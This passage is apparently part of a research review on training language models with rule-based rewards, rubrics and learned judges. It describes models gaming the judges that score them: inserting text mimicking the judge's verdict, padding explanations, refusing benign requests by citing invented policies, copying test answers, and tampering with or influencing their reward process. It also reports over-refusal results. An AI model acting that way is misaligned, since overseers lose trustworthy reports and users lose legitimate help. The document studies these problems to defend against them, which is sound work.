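Mu and colleagues fitted the real weights to examples. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model generated four answers of different quality, which the written rules then ranked. The fitting program tries to make each better answer's total exceed each worse answer's by at least 1. For each pair, it calculates a loss:

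loss = max(0, 1 + total of the worse answer − total of the better answer)

If the weight for forbidden content in the example were −2, the harmful answer's total would be 1.8, higher than the judgmental refusal's 1.0. The pair would have a loss of 1 + 1.8 − 1.0 = 1.8, so the program would make the weight more negative. At −4, all three pairs have a loss of zero. The real system used between 18 and 23 features for each type of response, few enough for a laptop to fit the weights in minutes. Researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the prompts for checking propositions.

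They then compared three chatbots, with researchers on the team rating the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score weights both columns equally, so an operator who worries more about forbidden content could reasonably prefer the model trained on human labels. The lead over the helpfulness-only model is also small, at 1.3 points with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The rules made a clearer difference on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where automated checks found that the share of answers without forbidden content rose from 69% to 96%, compared with nearly 100% with human labels.

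Two further experiments with a smaller chatbot test the combination more directly. When the researchers dropped the helpfulness score for safety-related prompts, the chatbot refused slightly more harmless requests. When they added the rules to a reward model trained on human safety labels, refusals of harmless requests fell by 16%. The learned score and the written rules each reduced some of the excess caution that the other produced alone.

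In the researchers' first attempt with human labels, without the rules, the chatbot refused every harmless request in the test. The raters had detailed instructions, but only a third of their data for harmless prompts included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Applying the rules directly avoids this problem, but the results then depend on how accurately a model checks them. Accuracy on the propositions ranged from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest.

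Mu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method suits behaviour that is easy to break into propositions, and that moving supervision from people to a language model could magnify the model's biases.

### A separate rubric for every prompt

Since 2025, researchers have taken this further by giving each prompt its own list of weighted criteria, called a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the usual reward for a maths problem, 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise, as a rubric with a single criterion. Criteria for things an answer should avoid can have negative weights, as in the formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

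*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies rubrics to the safety of language models that use tools, such as web search or file management. The rubrics cover the choice of tools, the inputs to those tools, the safety of the final response, and helpfulness. At OpenAI, people wrote the rules and a language model checked them. In RUBAS, a language model (GPT-5.1) writes the criteria for each task from templates, and ordinary code checks all of them except whether a response is a refusal, which a model judges.

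They trained on 2,353 tasks, 2,000 of them harmful, and compared the rubrics with two simpler rewards. One was a fixed rule that rewarded the learner on a harmful request only if the learner refused and used no tools. The other was a guard model, a learned judge that labelled the learner's conduct safe or unsafe. In the table, risk is an average over four safety benchmarks, and utility is accuracy in using tools.

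| Reward | Qwen3-8B: risk | Qwen3-8B: utility | Qwen3-14B: risk | Qwen3-14B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 52.7% | 83.7% | 54.8% | 85.3% |
| Fixed rule | 24.2% | 80.8% | 26.4% | 81.2% |
| Guard model | 26.0% | 79.2% | 27.7% | 82.3% |
| Rubrics | 15.9% | 79.5% | 24.8% | 82.5% |

The rubrics clearly did best on the smaller model but were only 1.6 points ahead of the fixed rule on the larger one. On a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, training with the fixed rule or the guard model broke the learner's ability to use tools, while training with the rubrics cut risk from 37.1% to 28.2% and slightly raised utility.

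These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the benefit of combining rules with a learned judge. The rubrics contain far more detail than either alternative, and none of the comparisons simply adds the guard model to the fixed rule. Rubrics revised by people were also generally stricter than those written by language models, so automatic rubrics may approve some conduct they shouldn't.

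Some evidence from outside safety supports mixing rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones outperformed using either alone.

### Putting fixed code in charge of the judge

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that a model judge should only advise, and that fixed code should be able to overrule its approval. The evidence comes from systems where one language model, the optimiser, rewrites the instructions for another that reviews contracts or code. The optimiser searches for whatever scores higher, although this is not reinforcement learning because no model's parameters change.

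In one system, a judge checked whether the reviewing model's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The optimiser produced an instruction to surround every explanation with stock phrases full of words that made the judge more likely to pass it. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model got no better at finding defects.

Improving the judge was difficult. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 software directories until it exactly matched the human scores 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%, which implies about 41% on the other 39. Engineers had scored only the first 15, and a language model calibrated against their scores had labelled the rest. Errors in those labels may explain part of the drop. Four rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions did not raise agreement, but making it write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6%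 to 51.9%.

Wahi therefore runs fixed checks before and after the judge. Code first checks each proposed change for problems, such as breaking the output format or telling the model to read files. The judge sees only the changes that pass, so it cannot approve one that the code has rejected. If the judge approves a change, the system applies it, runs the tests again, and undoes the change if the pass rate falls.

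Over about 50 rounds, these checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. The judge had approved six of them, but they made performance worse, in one case cutting a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two others exceeded the checks' limit on examples, but the optimiser's instructions had given it a higher limit, so not every rejection prevented harm.

Wahi also recommends planting a test case that no system can pass without cheating. In one set of 47 cases, models with access to stored files copied the answers and scored 100%, compared with 68.1% without access. The copying was evident because they passed a faulty case that had no sensible answer.

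Fixed code can also be unreliable. In an early version, an optimiser deleted a judge's entire rubric, and the judge stopped producing scores. The code silently filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. Those scores happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's had been, so the system adopted the broken instructions. A format check would not have stopped the padded explanations, because they were valid text. Running the tests again would not have helped either if the same judge scored them.

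### A veto or a weighted sum

In a reward formula, the equivalent of letting code overrule the judge is a veto. *CARE* (2026), a method for training language models with rubrics, writes it as multiplication:

R = quality score × s₁ × s₂ × …

Each s is 1 if the answer respects a particular hard constraint and 0 if it doesn't, so one breach reduces the reward to zero.

Suppose an employer asks a clinic's assistant why an employee missed work. In one response, the assistant reveals the diagnosis in a warm, helpful tone, and a learned judge mistakenly scores it 0.9. In another, the assistant declines and explains how to ask for the employee's consent, and the judge scores it 0.4. A written rule forbids disclosure without consent, and a program can check that the clinic has no consent on file.

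| Reward | Reveals the diagnosis | Declines |
|---|---|---|
| Learned judge alone | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Judge's score with a veto | 0 | 0.4 |
| 70% judge, 30% rule | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The veto removes the reward when the judge wrongly approves an answer that breaks the rule. Under the weighted sum, the rule-breaking answer still wins because the judge's high score outweighs the breach.

A larger weight on the rule solves this. A weight above one third is enough for these two answers, and a weight above one half is enough for any pair if the judge's scores stay between 0 and 1. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) applies a similar principle to rubrics by prompting a judge to weight each prohibition so that breaking it lowers the score by at least as much as the answer could gain by including more of the desired content.

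Alcaraz's objection that a fixed penalty may be too small also applies here. In the example based on OpenAI's formula, if the harmful answer's helpfulness score were 7 instead of 4, its total would be 2.8, higher than the polite refusal's. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. With the largest weights, the chatbot was about as safe as the one trained on human labels, but it refused more harmless requests than it did with fitted weights.

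Some vetoes apply to only part of the reward. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a "failure clause" removes all credit for one dimension of an answer, but good scores on the other dimensions can still make up for it. RUBAS also limits the penalty for breaking a strict criterion to one dimension, then averages the scores across dimensions. With equal weights, a learner that gets a penalty of −1 on one dimension and perfect scores of 1 on the other three still gets 0.5. It would get the same reward if it broke no strict criterion and met three quarters of the criteria in every dimension.

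*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) tested two ways of using rubrics, either to accept or reject groups of answers or as an extra term in the reward. Accepting or rejecting groups worked better for revising paragraphs and for answering medical questions. With the extra term, the model learned to leave paragraphs unrevised. These were not moral tasks, but the result suggests that the way designers combine the same judgments can matter a good deal.

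### When a veto does harm

A veto also prevents the learned judge from correcting the rule's mistakes. Suppose an emergency doctor asks the clinic's assistant about an unconscious patient's allergies, and the patient has never given consent. The judge correctly gives 0.95 for answering and 0.1 for refusing, but the veto reduces the reward for answering to 0, so refusing earns more. Under the 70–30 sum, answering earns about 0.67 and refusing 0.37. The designers could add an exception for emergencies, as in Chaput's systems of arguments, but they would have to anticipate the need for it.

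Vetoes also give coarse feedback, as Chaput's judges do. RUBAS trains by comparing eight attempts at each task, and if a veto gave all eight zero, the scores would not show which was least bad. Multiplying by zero also fails if scores can be negative, because a vetoed answer would get 0 and beat an acceptable one with −0.2. Designers would have to give breaches the lowest possible score instead.

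The value of the combination also depends on how the rule is checked. A program can look up whether consent is on file, but deciding whether a message is cruel usually takes another learned judge. If that judge misses a breach, the veto does not apply. The combination is most useful when the rule check and the main judge make different mistakes, and it adds little if the same model does both jobs.

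Finally, hard rules can conflict. Tennant and colleagues recall an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot stops doing its task because two of its laws conflict, leaving its human colleagues in danger. If every available action breaks a hard rule, every action earns zero reward, so the reward doesn't steer the learner toward the least harmful one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a softer alternative that keeps safety and helpfulness as separate objectives and treats safety as a constraint. Designers would still have to decide how much harm the constraint allows.

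## Can the learner exploit the judge's mistakes?

A frozen judge makes the same mistakes throughout training. A learner can gain reward from them without understanding the judge or meaning to deceive it, because the training algorithm strengthens whatever behavior scored well. In Wahi's review system, padding the explanations increased reward in this way without improving the reviews.

### How training reinforces an error

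A bad answer becomes more common only if the learner produces it and the judge approves it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × production rate × false-positive rate

The production rate is the share of the learner's answers that contain a particular flaw, and the false-positive rate is the share of those flawed answers that the judge approves. Exposure is therefore the number of times per step that the flaw earns a reward.

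Suppose a language model is learning to handle requests for other people's personal information and writes 256 answers per step. The rates in the table are invented.

| Flaw | Production rate | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the information with an apology | 4% | 20% | 2.05 |
| Falsely claims that the person has consented | 0.3% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Answers with a string of symbols | 0% | 100% | 0 |

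The learner never writes the symbols, so they never earn a reward, while the apology earns one three times as often as the false claim. Each reward also makes the learner write the apology more often. If its production rate doubles to 8%, its exposure doubles too. Someone who tested only the judge would worry most about the symbols and least about the apology.

How much a reward affects the learner depends on how the judge scores its other answers to the same prompt. Lyu and colleagues used a common algorithm that compares eight answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the judge approves only one of the eight, that answer gets a weight of 2.47, but if it approves six, each of those gets 0.54. A flawed answer that the judge approves therefore has the most influence when the judge rejects most of the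 learner's other answers to that prompt.

The same reasoning applies to written standards. A formula or rule gives the same verdict every time, so a particular gap usually has a false-positive rate of either 0 or 100%. In Chaput's example, the learner that hoards energy would collect its bonus every cycle. A learned judge's errors are less regular, but nobody can list them by inspecting the judge.

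### Why an imperfect reward is rarely safe

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any imperfect reward ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The theorem has a short proof for learners that can choose between policies by tossing a coin at the start and then follow the chosen policy throughout. Suppose the best policy scores 10 on both the true reward and the judge's reward, and the worst scores 0 on both. A third policy scores 6 on the true reward but 8 on the judge's.

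A learner that follows the best policy with 70% probability and the worst otherwise has an expected score of 7 on both scales. That makes it better than the third policy by the true reward (7 against 6), but the judge scores it lower (7 against 8). For any policy that the judge overrates or underrates, however slightly, a mixture can be found that produces such a reversal. Skalse and colleagues used a different argument to reach the same result for learners that choose afresh in each state. The result also holds if the learner considers only policies that score close to the judge's maximum.

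The situation is better if the learner can choose only from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that some imperfect but safe reward then always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight that makes their proof fail in one special case, and derives the main theorem from a more general one.

Even when a safe reward exists, it can be hard to recognise. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and a robot earns 1 for each room it cleans. This reward is crude but safe. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the reward is no longer safe, because the robot earns more for cleaning the first two rooms than for cleaning the third alone, although the owner would prefer the third.

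None of these proofs depends on where the reward comes from, so they apply to a formula as much as to a language model. A written formula assigns an exact number, but that number can still be wrong. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before anyone relies on it. This is sensible advice for written rewards too.

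The theorem counts even trivial reversals. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a narrower definition of hackability, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It starts from a reference policy under which the imperfect reward and the true reward are correlated. The imperfect reward is hackable only if maximising it leads to a policy that is worse than the reference under the true reward. In the coin example, the policy the judge scores highest is also the best one, so the judge is not hackable by this definition. A learner that stopped training early could still end up with the third policy, which the judge overrates.

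### When more training makes things worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of the damage at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They generated 100,000 comparisons from it, used most of them to train smaller reward models, and then trained language models to get high scores from the smaller ones.

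The large model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. This is over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed the formula

R = d (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the learner has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly exploitation reduces them.

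With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at about 1.5 when d is 7.4. It falls back to zero by d = 20, and beyond that the learner does worse than before training. If a better judge lowers β to 0.15, the score peaks at about 3, when d is 20. In the experiments, α hardly depended on the size of the reward model, but β fell as the reward model grew, so larger reward models allowed more useful training.

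Random errors alone would not explain the fall. If a judge's errors are random and vary as much as the true quality of the answers, Gao and colleagues calculate that half of any increase in the judge's score is real, so quality rises more slowly than the score but does not fall. A fall requires errors of another kind, such as a consistent preference for something other than quality.

More comparisons also helped, once there were about 2,000 or more, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the study found no explicit law for the amount of data. A penalty for drifting from the original model worked much like stopping training early. Methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a reward model, still have the problem, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula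 fits them.

### Eight frozen judges and a mathematics test

Gao and colleagues' learners improved before they got worse. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found hardly any improvement when the reward came from prompted language models that had no special training as judges.

The task was GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The learners were two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems before training. Eight frozen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters served as judges, in 12 pairings with the learners. The judge read a problem and a solution, without the correct answer, and was asked whether the final answer was right. The probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" determined the reward. Each pairing had two to four runs of 150 to 250 steps.

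With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the share of the smaller learner's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91, but the learner's average accuracy never rose above its starting value of 0.33 and was 0.25 after 150 steps. The table shows this learner's results under seven judges. Wang set each judge's threshold to accept 80% of correct answers at the start.

| Judge | Judge quality at the start | Wrong answers accepted: start | Wrong answers accepted: steps 101–150 | Learner's accuracy at step 150 |
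|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

Judge quality is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across all 12 pairings, average accuracy never rose by more than 3.7 percentage points at any test, which is about one standard error.

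To check whether the judges were responsible, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger learner's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges caused its earlier failure to improve. The smaller learner gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat results under the better judges may be due as much to the short training as to the judges. The short training doesn't explain its collapse under the weaker judges, because it still solved about 32% of the problems after training on correct answers.

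Engineers who watched only the training data could easily have missed the problem. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the share of correct answers during training rose, for example from 24% to 39% with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Wang examined four of these pairings and found that the learners had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers they were already most likely to give. They made fewer random errors, but their most likely answers were no better.

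To compare the depth of exploitation, Wang calculated how much of each judge's remaining resistance disappeared:

(later false-positive rate − initial rate) ÷ (1 − initial rate)

For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, this value is (0.86 − 0.27) ÷ 0.73, or about 0.81. Better judges tended to have lower values, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The larger judge in each model family had the lower value, but size was a poor predictor across families. The largest Qwen, Llama and OLMo judges had values of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

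Wang also tested whether exploitation starts sooner when the judge has less of an advantage over the learner. In two planned comparisons, exploitation instead started sooner with the judge that had the larger advantage. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of a judge's advantage from that of its quality. Only one judge was smaller than its learner, and it solved about as many problems as the learner, so the experiment provides little evidence about learners that are much more capable than their judge.

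The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the learner derives each number correctly but adds them to get 31 instead of 41. Of 220 such answers, 127 used a wrong plan, such as one with a missing step, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread the problem. The answers that fooled the judges were generally shorter than the wrong answers the judges rejected, so the learner was not fooling them by writing more.

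The study has limits. Both learners were tiny by current standards, the judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning, and the only task was school mathematics. Wang, the only author, chose some of the analyses after seeing results. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model by Anthropic, ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction. Wang checked the figures himself and set the plan for each stage before its runs, but replication by another team would be valuable.

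### Predicting which flaw the learner will exploit

Lyu and colleagues studied cruder flaws, which they could list before training. They gave the judges 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The judges also had the correct answer to each mathematics problem, yet one of them, a model trained specially to check answers, accepted "{" on 63% of problems.

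The learner, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced almost none of these answers by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 responses fitted any of the 14 patterns. The researchers therefore introduced the patterns through brief preliminary training, at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%, and rotated the rates so that each pattern was common in some runs and rare in others. They measured production and false-positive rates before reinforcement learning began and recorded the exposure of every pattern.

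The learner exploited the judge's mistakes in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. Six further runs each had only two planted patterns, chosen so that either the false-positive rate or the production rate alone would indicate the wrong pattern. The table shows how often each measure identified the flaw that the learner exploited first.

| Measure | Main runs (12) | Two-pattern runs (6) |
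|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 |
| Production rate alone | 2 | 4 |

Exposure also predicted when exploitation of a flaw would rise sharply. In the main runs, this happened only after the flaw had produced between 234 and 804 rewards, so a flaw with twice the exposure took about half as long to reach that point.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the learner would exploit it. The specially trained checker was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the model it was based on. But on hard problems, the learner exploited the checker in all three runs and the original model in only one, because the checker accepted the planted patterns more often.

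The learner did not exploit the judge's mistakes on problems it could usually solve. On the hard problems, where it had succeeded in only one or two of eight attempts, a flaw that the judge approved carried about 2.6 times as much weight in training.

The researchers also tested the effect of fixing a flaw. In four runs, they used a rule to reject one pattern. In three of those runs, exposure correctly predicted which of the other patterns the learner would exploit first. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern originally exploited, the learner took only 10 and 20 steps longer to exploit another. A repair like Chaput's extra argument against hoarding might likewise just lead the learner to exploit another flaw, although nobody has tested this.

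Exposure predicts only which flaw the learner exploits first. In some runs, once that flaw appeared in most answers, another flaw that the judge accepted more often replaced it.

These predictions depend on a list of known flaws, and the researchers had to plant those flaws to see any exploitation within 300 steps. Some newer judges also resist such tricks well. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, accepted each planted string on at most 1.5% of problems. The fluent mistakes in Wang's experiment are probably the more lasting concern, because nobody can list them beforehand.

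### Judges that reason before they score

A judge might be harder to exploit if it is larger or reasons before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested both remedies in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests such as creative writing, which have no single correct answer.

A large model, gpt-oss-120b, stood in for a trusted evaluator. The researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, used those judges to train three language models, and then had gpt-oss-120b evaluate the results.

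When the judges scored answers directly, the learner exploited their mistakes every time. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving a judge a rubric that the large model wrote for each request raised its agreement with that model from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but did not prevent exploitation. Penalizing the learner for drifting from the original model did not prevent it either.

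The judges that reasoned first seemed to solve the problem, since the large model kept giving their learners higher scores. One of these judges had an agreement of 89.3, slightly lower than that of the judge with rubrics, so agreement on a fixed set of answers does little to predict how well a judge will work during training.

When the researchers read more than 100 of one learner's answers, they found the same strategy in all of them. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, for example, the learner refused, cited a policy it had invented, and added a note saying that the refusal was correct. Warnings in the large model's prompt did not stop it from being fooled. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged a separate test of creative writing. The learner, a model with only 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on that test, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

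The learner trained with reasoning judges had thus learned tricks that also fooled the trusted evaluator. Without the manual check, Liu and colleagues would have mistaken this result for a clear success.

### Several judges at once

Designers can also use a group of judges, called an ensemble, and reward only what all of them approve. Wang notes that Coste and colleagues proposed ensembles of reward models in 2024 as a remedy for over-optimisation.

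The benefit of using several judges depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each approve 20% of the apologetic disclosures in the first example. If their errors are independent, all three approve only 0.2³ = 0.8% of them, and exposure falls from 2.05 to 0.08. If they all make the same errors, they still approve 20%, and exposure stays at 2.05.

Real judges seem to fall somewhere between these extremes. Wang gave a Llama judge the answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the larger ones fooled it to some extent. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a single strategy worked on two OpenAI models. These results suggest choosing judges from different families. But neither study trained a learner against an ensemble, so they don't show how much one would help.

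Requiring every judge to approve is also a version of Chaput's minimum, and it can get stuck in the same way.

### A critic that argues against the learner

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind kept the judge frozen but helped it. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge.

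Without a critic, the learner soon exploited the judge, and reward rose while accuracy fell. The learner began inserting comments made to look like the judge's own verdict, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic that reads each solution and argues it is wrong. The judge reads both sides and votes eight times. If six votes favour the solution, the learner gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

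| Training | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the correct answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling. This stability is more useful than the two-percentage-point gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

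The critic can also exploit the judge. In early tests without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, exploitation came sooner, and the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the learner's solution. Letting the learner reply to the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness.

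Instructions had little effect compared with rewards. One version of the prompt asked the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic learned to object anyway because it was rewarded only for objections. Two other remedies, comparing solutions in pairs and making the learner number its steps, did worse than the judge alone.

Sukovic and Radanovic's medical judge also stayed accurate when it faced agents trained through debate. But Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones when the subject is values. A critic rewarded only for objecting could cause particular trouble with moral decisions, because people can object to something in almost any of them. The learner might then learn to choose conduct that is hard to criticise over conduct that is right.

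### What carries over to moral feedback

A learner can exploit a moral judge in the same way, since it needs only to produce a kind of bad conduct and receive approval for it. But most of these researchers detected exploitation by comparing the judge's verdicts with correct answers, which moral feedback usually lacks. If Wang's judge had been a moral one, its designers would have seen only that approval rose from 57% to 91%, and they might have mistaken this for moral progress.

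Liu and colleagues came closest to the moral case, and they discovered the trick only by reading the answers, where it was easy to spot. A moral counterpart to Wang's fluent mistakes would be harder to spot. For example, if a well-argued recommendation left out one of the people affected, a judge that saw only the recommendation could not tell who was missing.

Some moral tasks have a partial answer key, such as the students' marks in the Jiminy Cricket games. Researchers could use these marks to check, throughout training, whether harm falls as quickly as the judge's objections do. This check would reveal exploitation only for the kinds of harm the students marked.

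The results on hard problems suggest looking first at cases where a moral judge rejects nearly everything the learner does, because the rare bad action it approves then has more influence on training. Making a judge stricter could therefore backfire unless it also approves fewer bad actions. The risk is probably highest where the task conflicts with good conduct, since few answers are acceptable there.

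These studies don't show that written standards are safer, because none of them ran the same test on a formula or a rule-based judge. AJAR's judges read the state of a simulation rather than the learner's words, so fluent wording can't mislead them. But a learner could still exploit them by acting in ways that fit their arguments and defeat their purpose. Nobody has measured whether this weakness does more harm than being misled by wording.

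### A test of all three kinds of judge

A direct comparison would involve training the same learner on the same moral task under a fixed formula, a rule-based judge and a learned judge. Chaput's smart grid would suit this because a formula and a set of arguments can both use its numbers, and a language model could read a description of each step.

Three teams would receive the same written account of what good conduct means in the grid. Each team would have the same amount of time to build a judge and would then freeze it. A fourth group of learners would train without any moral reward. The grid should produce some situations that the account doesn't mention, to give the learned judge a fair test.

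At regular intervals, people who had no part in building the judges would rate samples of each learner's behavior without knowing which judge had trained it. They should see what the learner did and how it affected each household, not just the learner's explanation, because human raters can be fooled too. Kenton and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback encouraged convincing but false answers.

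The researchers would then compare each judge's approval rate with the raters' throughout training. If both rise, the learner is improving, but if only the judge's rises, the learner is exploiting the judge. With 500 rated samples per judge at each interval, the raters' approval rate would be accurate to within about four percentage points, which is enough to detect a gap as large as the one in Wang's experiment.

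The raters' final verdict on each learner should count for more in the choice of judge than how accurately the learner's judge predicted it. A learned judge might be exploited more than a formula and still train the learner whose conduct people prefer, if the formula leaves out too much of what they care about.

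## Can the learner change the judge?

Engineers who find that a learner is exploiting a judge's mistakes will usually want to correct the judge. But if people can change a judge, the learner may be able to change it too, and a more lenient judge gives it more reward. Changing the judge goes further than exploiting its mistakes, which leaves the judge unchanged.

### Three routes

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term reward tampering for cases where a learner inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. The learner can do this in three ways.

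The learner can change the judge by altering the feedback the judge learns from. For example, an assistant might flatter the people whose ratings will train the next version of its reward model. This threatens any judge that designers retrain on new feedback, but not a fixed formula or a frozen learned judge. Rule-based judges like Chaput's are at risk only if designers revise the rules in response to the learner's behavior. If the judge and the learner share weights, training one also changes the other. In one self-judging model, the judgments became less decisive with training.

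The learner can change what the judge sees. In one of Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. This is a risk for every kind of judge, including a fixed reward function. A formula that subtracts 12 points for a broken vase subtracts nothing if the vacuum's camera is facing the wall.

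The learner can also alter the mechanism that delivers the reward, such as the program that computes it. This threatens every kind of judge, because the judge's verdict no longer determines the reward. A fixed formula is therefore immune only to tampering with feedback.

Everitt and colleagues wrote that most learners of their time were not capable of serious tampering. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding the evaluation's scorer.

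### What influence is worth

Suppose a judge hasn't settled how an assistant should treat private information and is equally likely to adopt standard A or standard B. The learner can earn a reward of 1 under A and 0.4 under B. If it inquires honestly and follows the answer, it earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 on average. If it can push the judge to A, it earns 1, which is 0.3 more. A learner that maximises reward would therefore give up any amount of reward below 0.3 to influence the judge, even if B is the better standard.

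*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses learners that maximise their reward function while still learning what it is. It calls the learning process riggable if the learner's policy affects the average of the standards the learner may end up with. In the example, the process is riggable because that average is half A and half B under honest inquiry but all A under pushing. In an unriggable process, the average is the same for every policy at every point during learning.

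A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. The right standard then depends only on facts about the environment, and the learner's actions affect only what it finds out about them:

P(standard | history) = Σ P(standard | environment) × P(environment | history)

The sum runs over all the environments the learner might be in.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and follows the answer. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the standard by choosing which parent to ask, and the process is riggable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but the child can still influence it.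 Each career has a 50% chance whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a learner plays white or black at chess, and the learner is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, the learner can swap the rewards so that it scores when its opponent wins. The swap doesn't change the average standard, because white and black are still equally likely to be the colour whose win is rewarded. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the learner swaps the rewards and then loses.

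Their main results assume that the interaction has a fixed length, with finitely many actions and observations, and that the learner knows the relevant probabilities:

- Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average standard after every complete history, provided that the set of possible environments is large enough.
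- A learner that does as well as possible under an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to score worse than some other policy by every standard it might learn.
- A process is riggable exactly when the standards can be relabelled, in a way that preserves weighted averages, so that the best policy does make such a choice.

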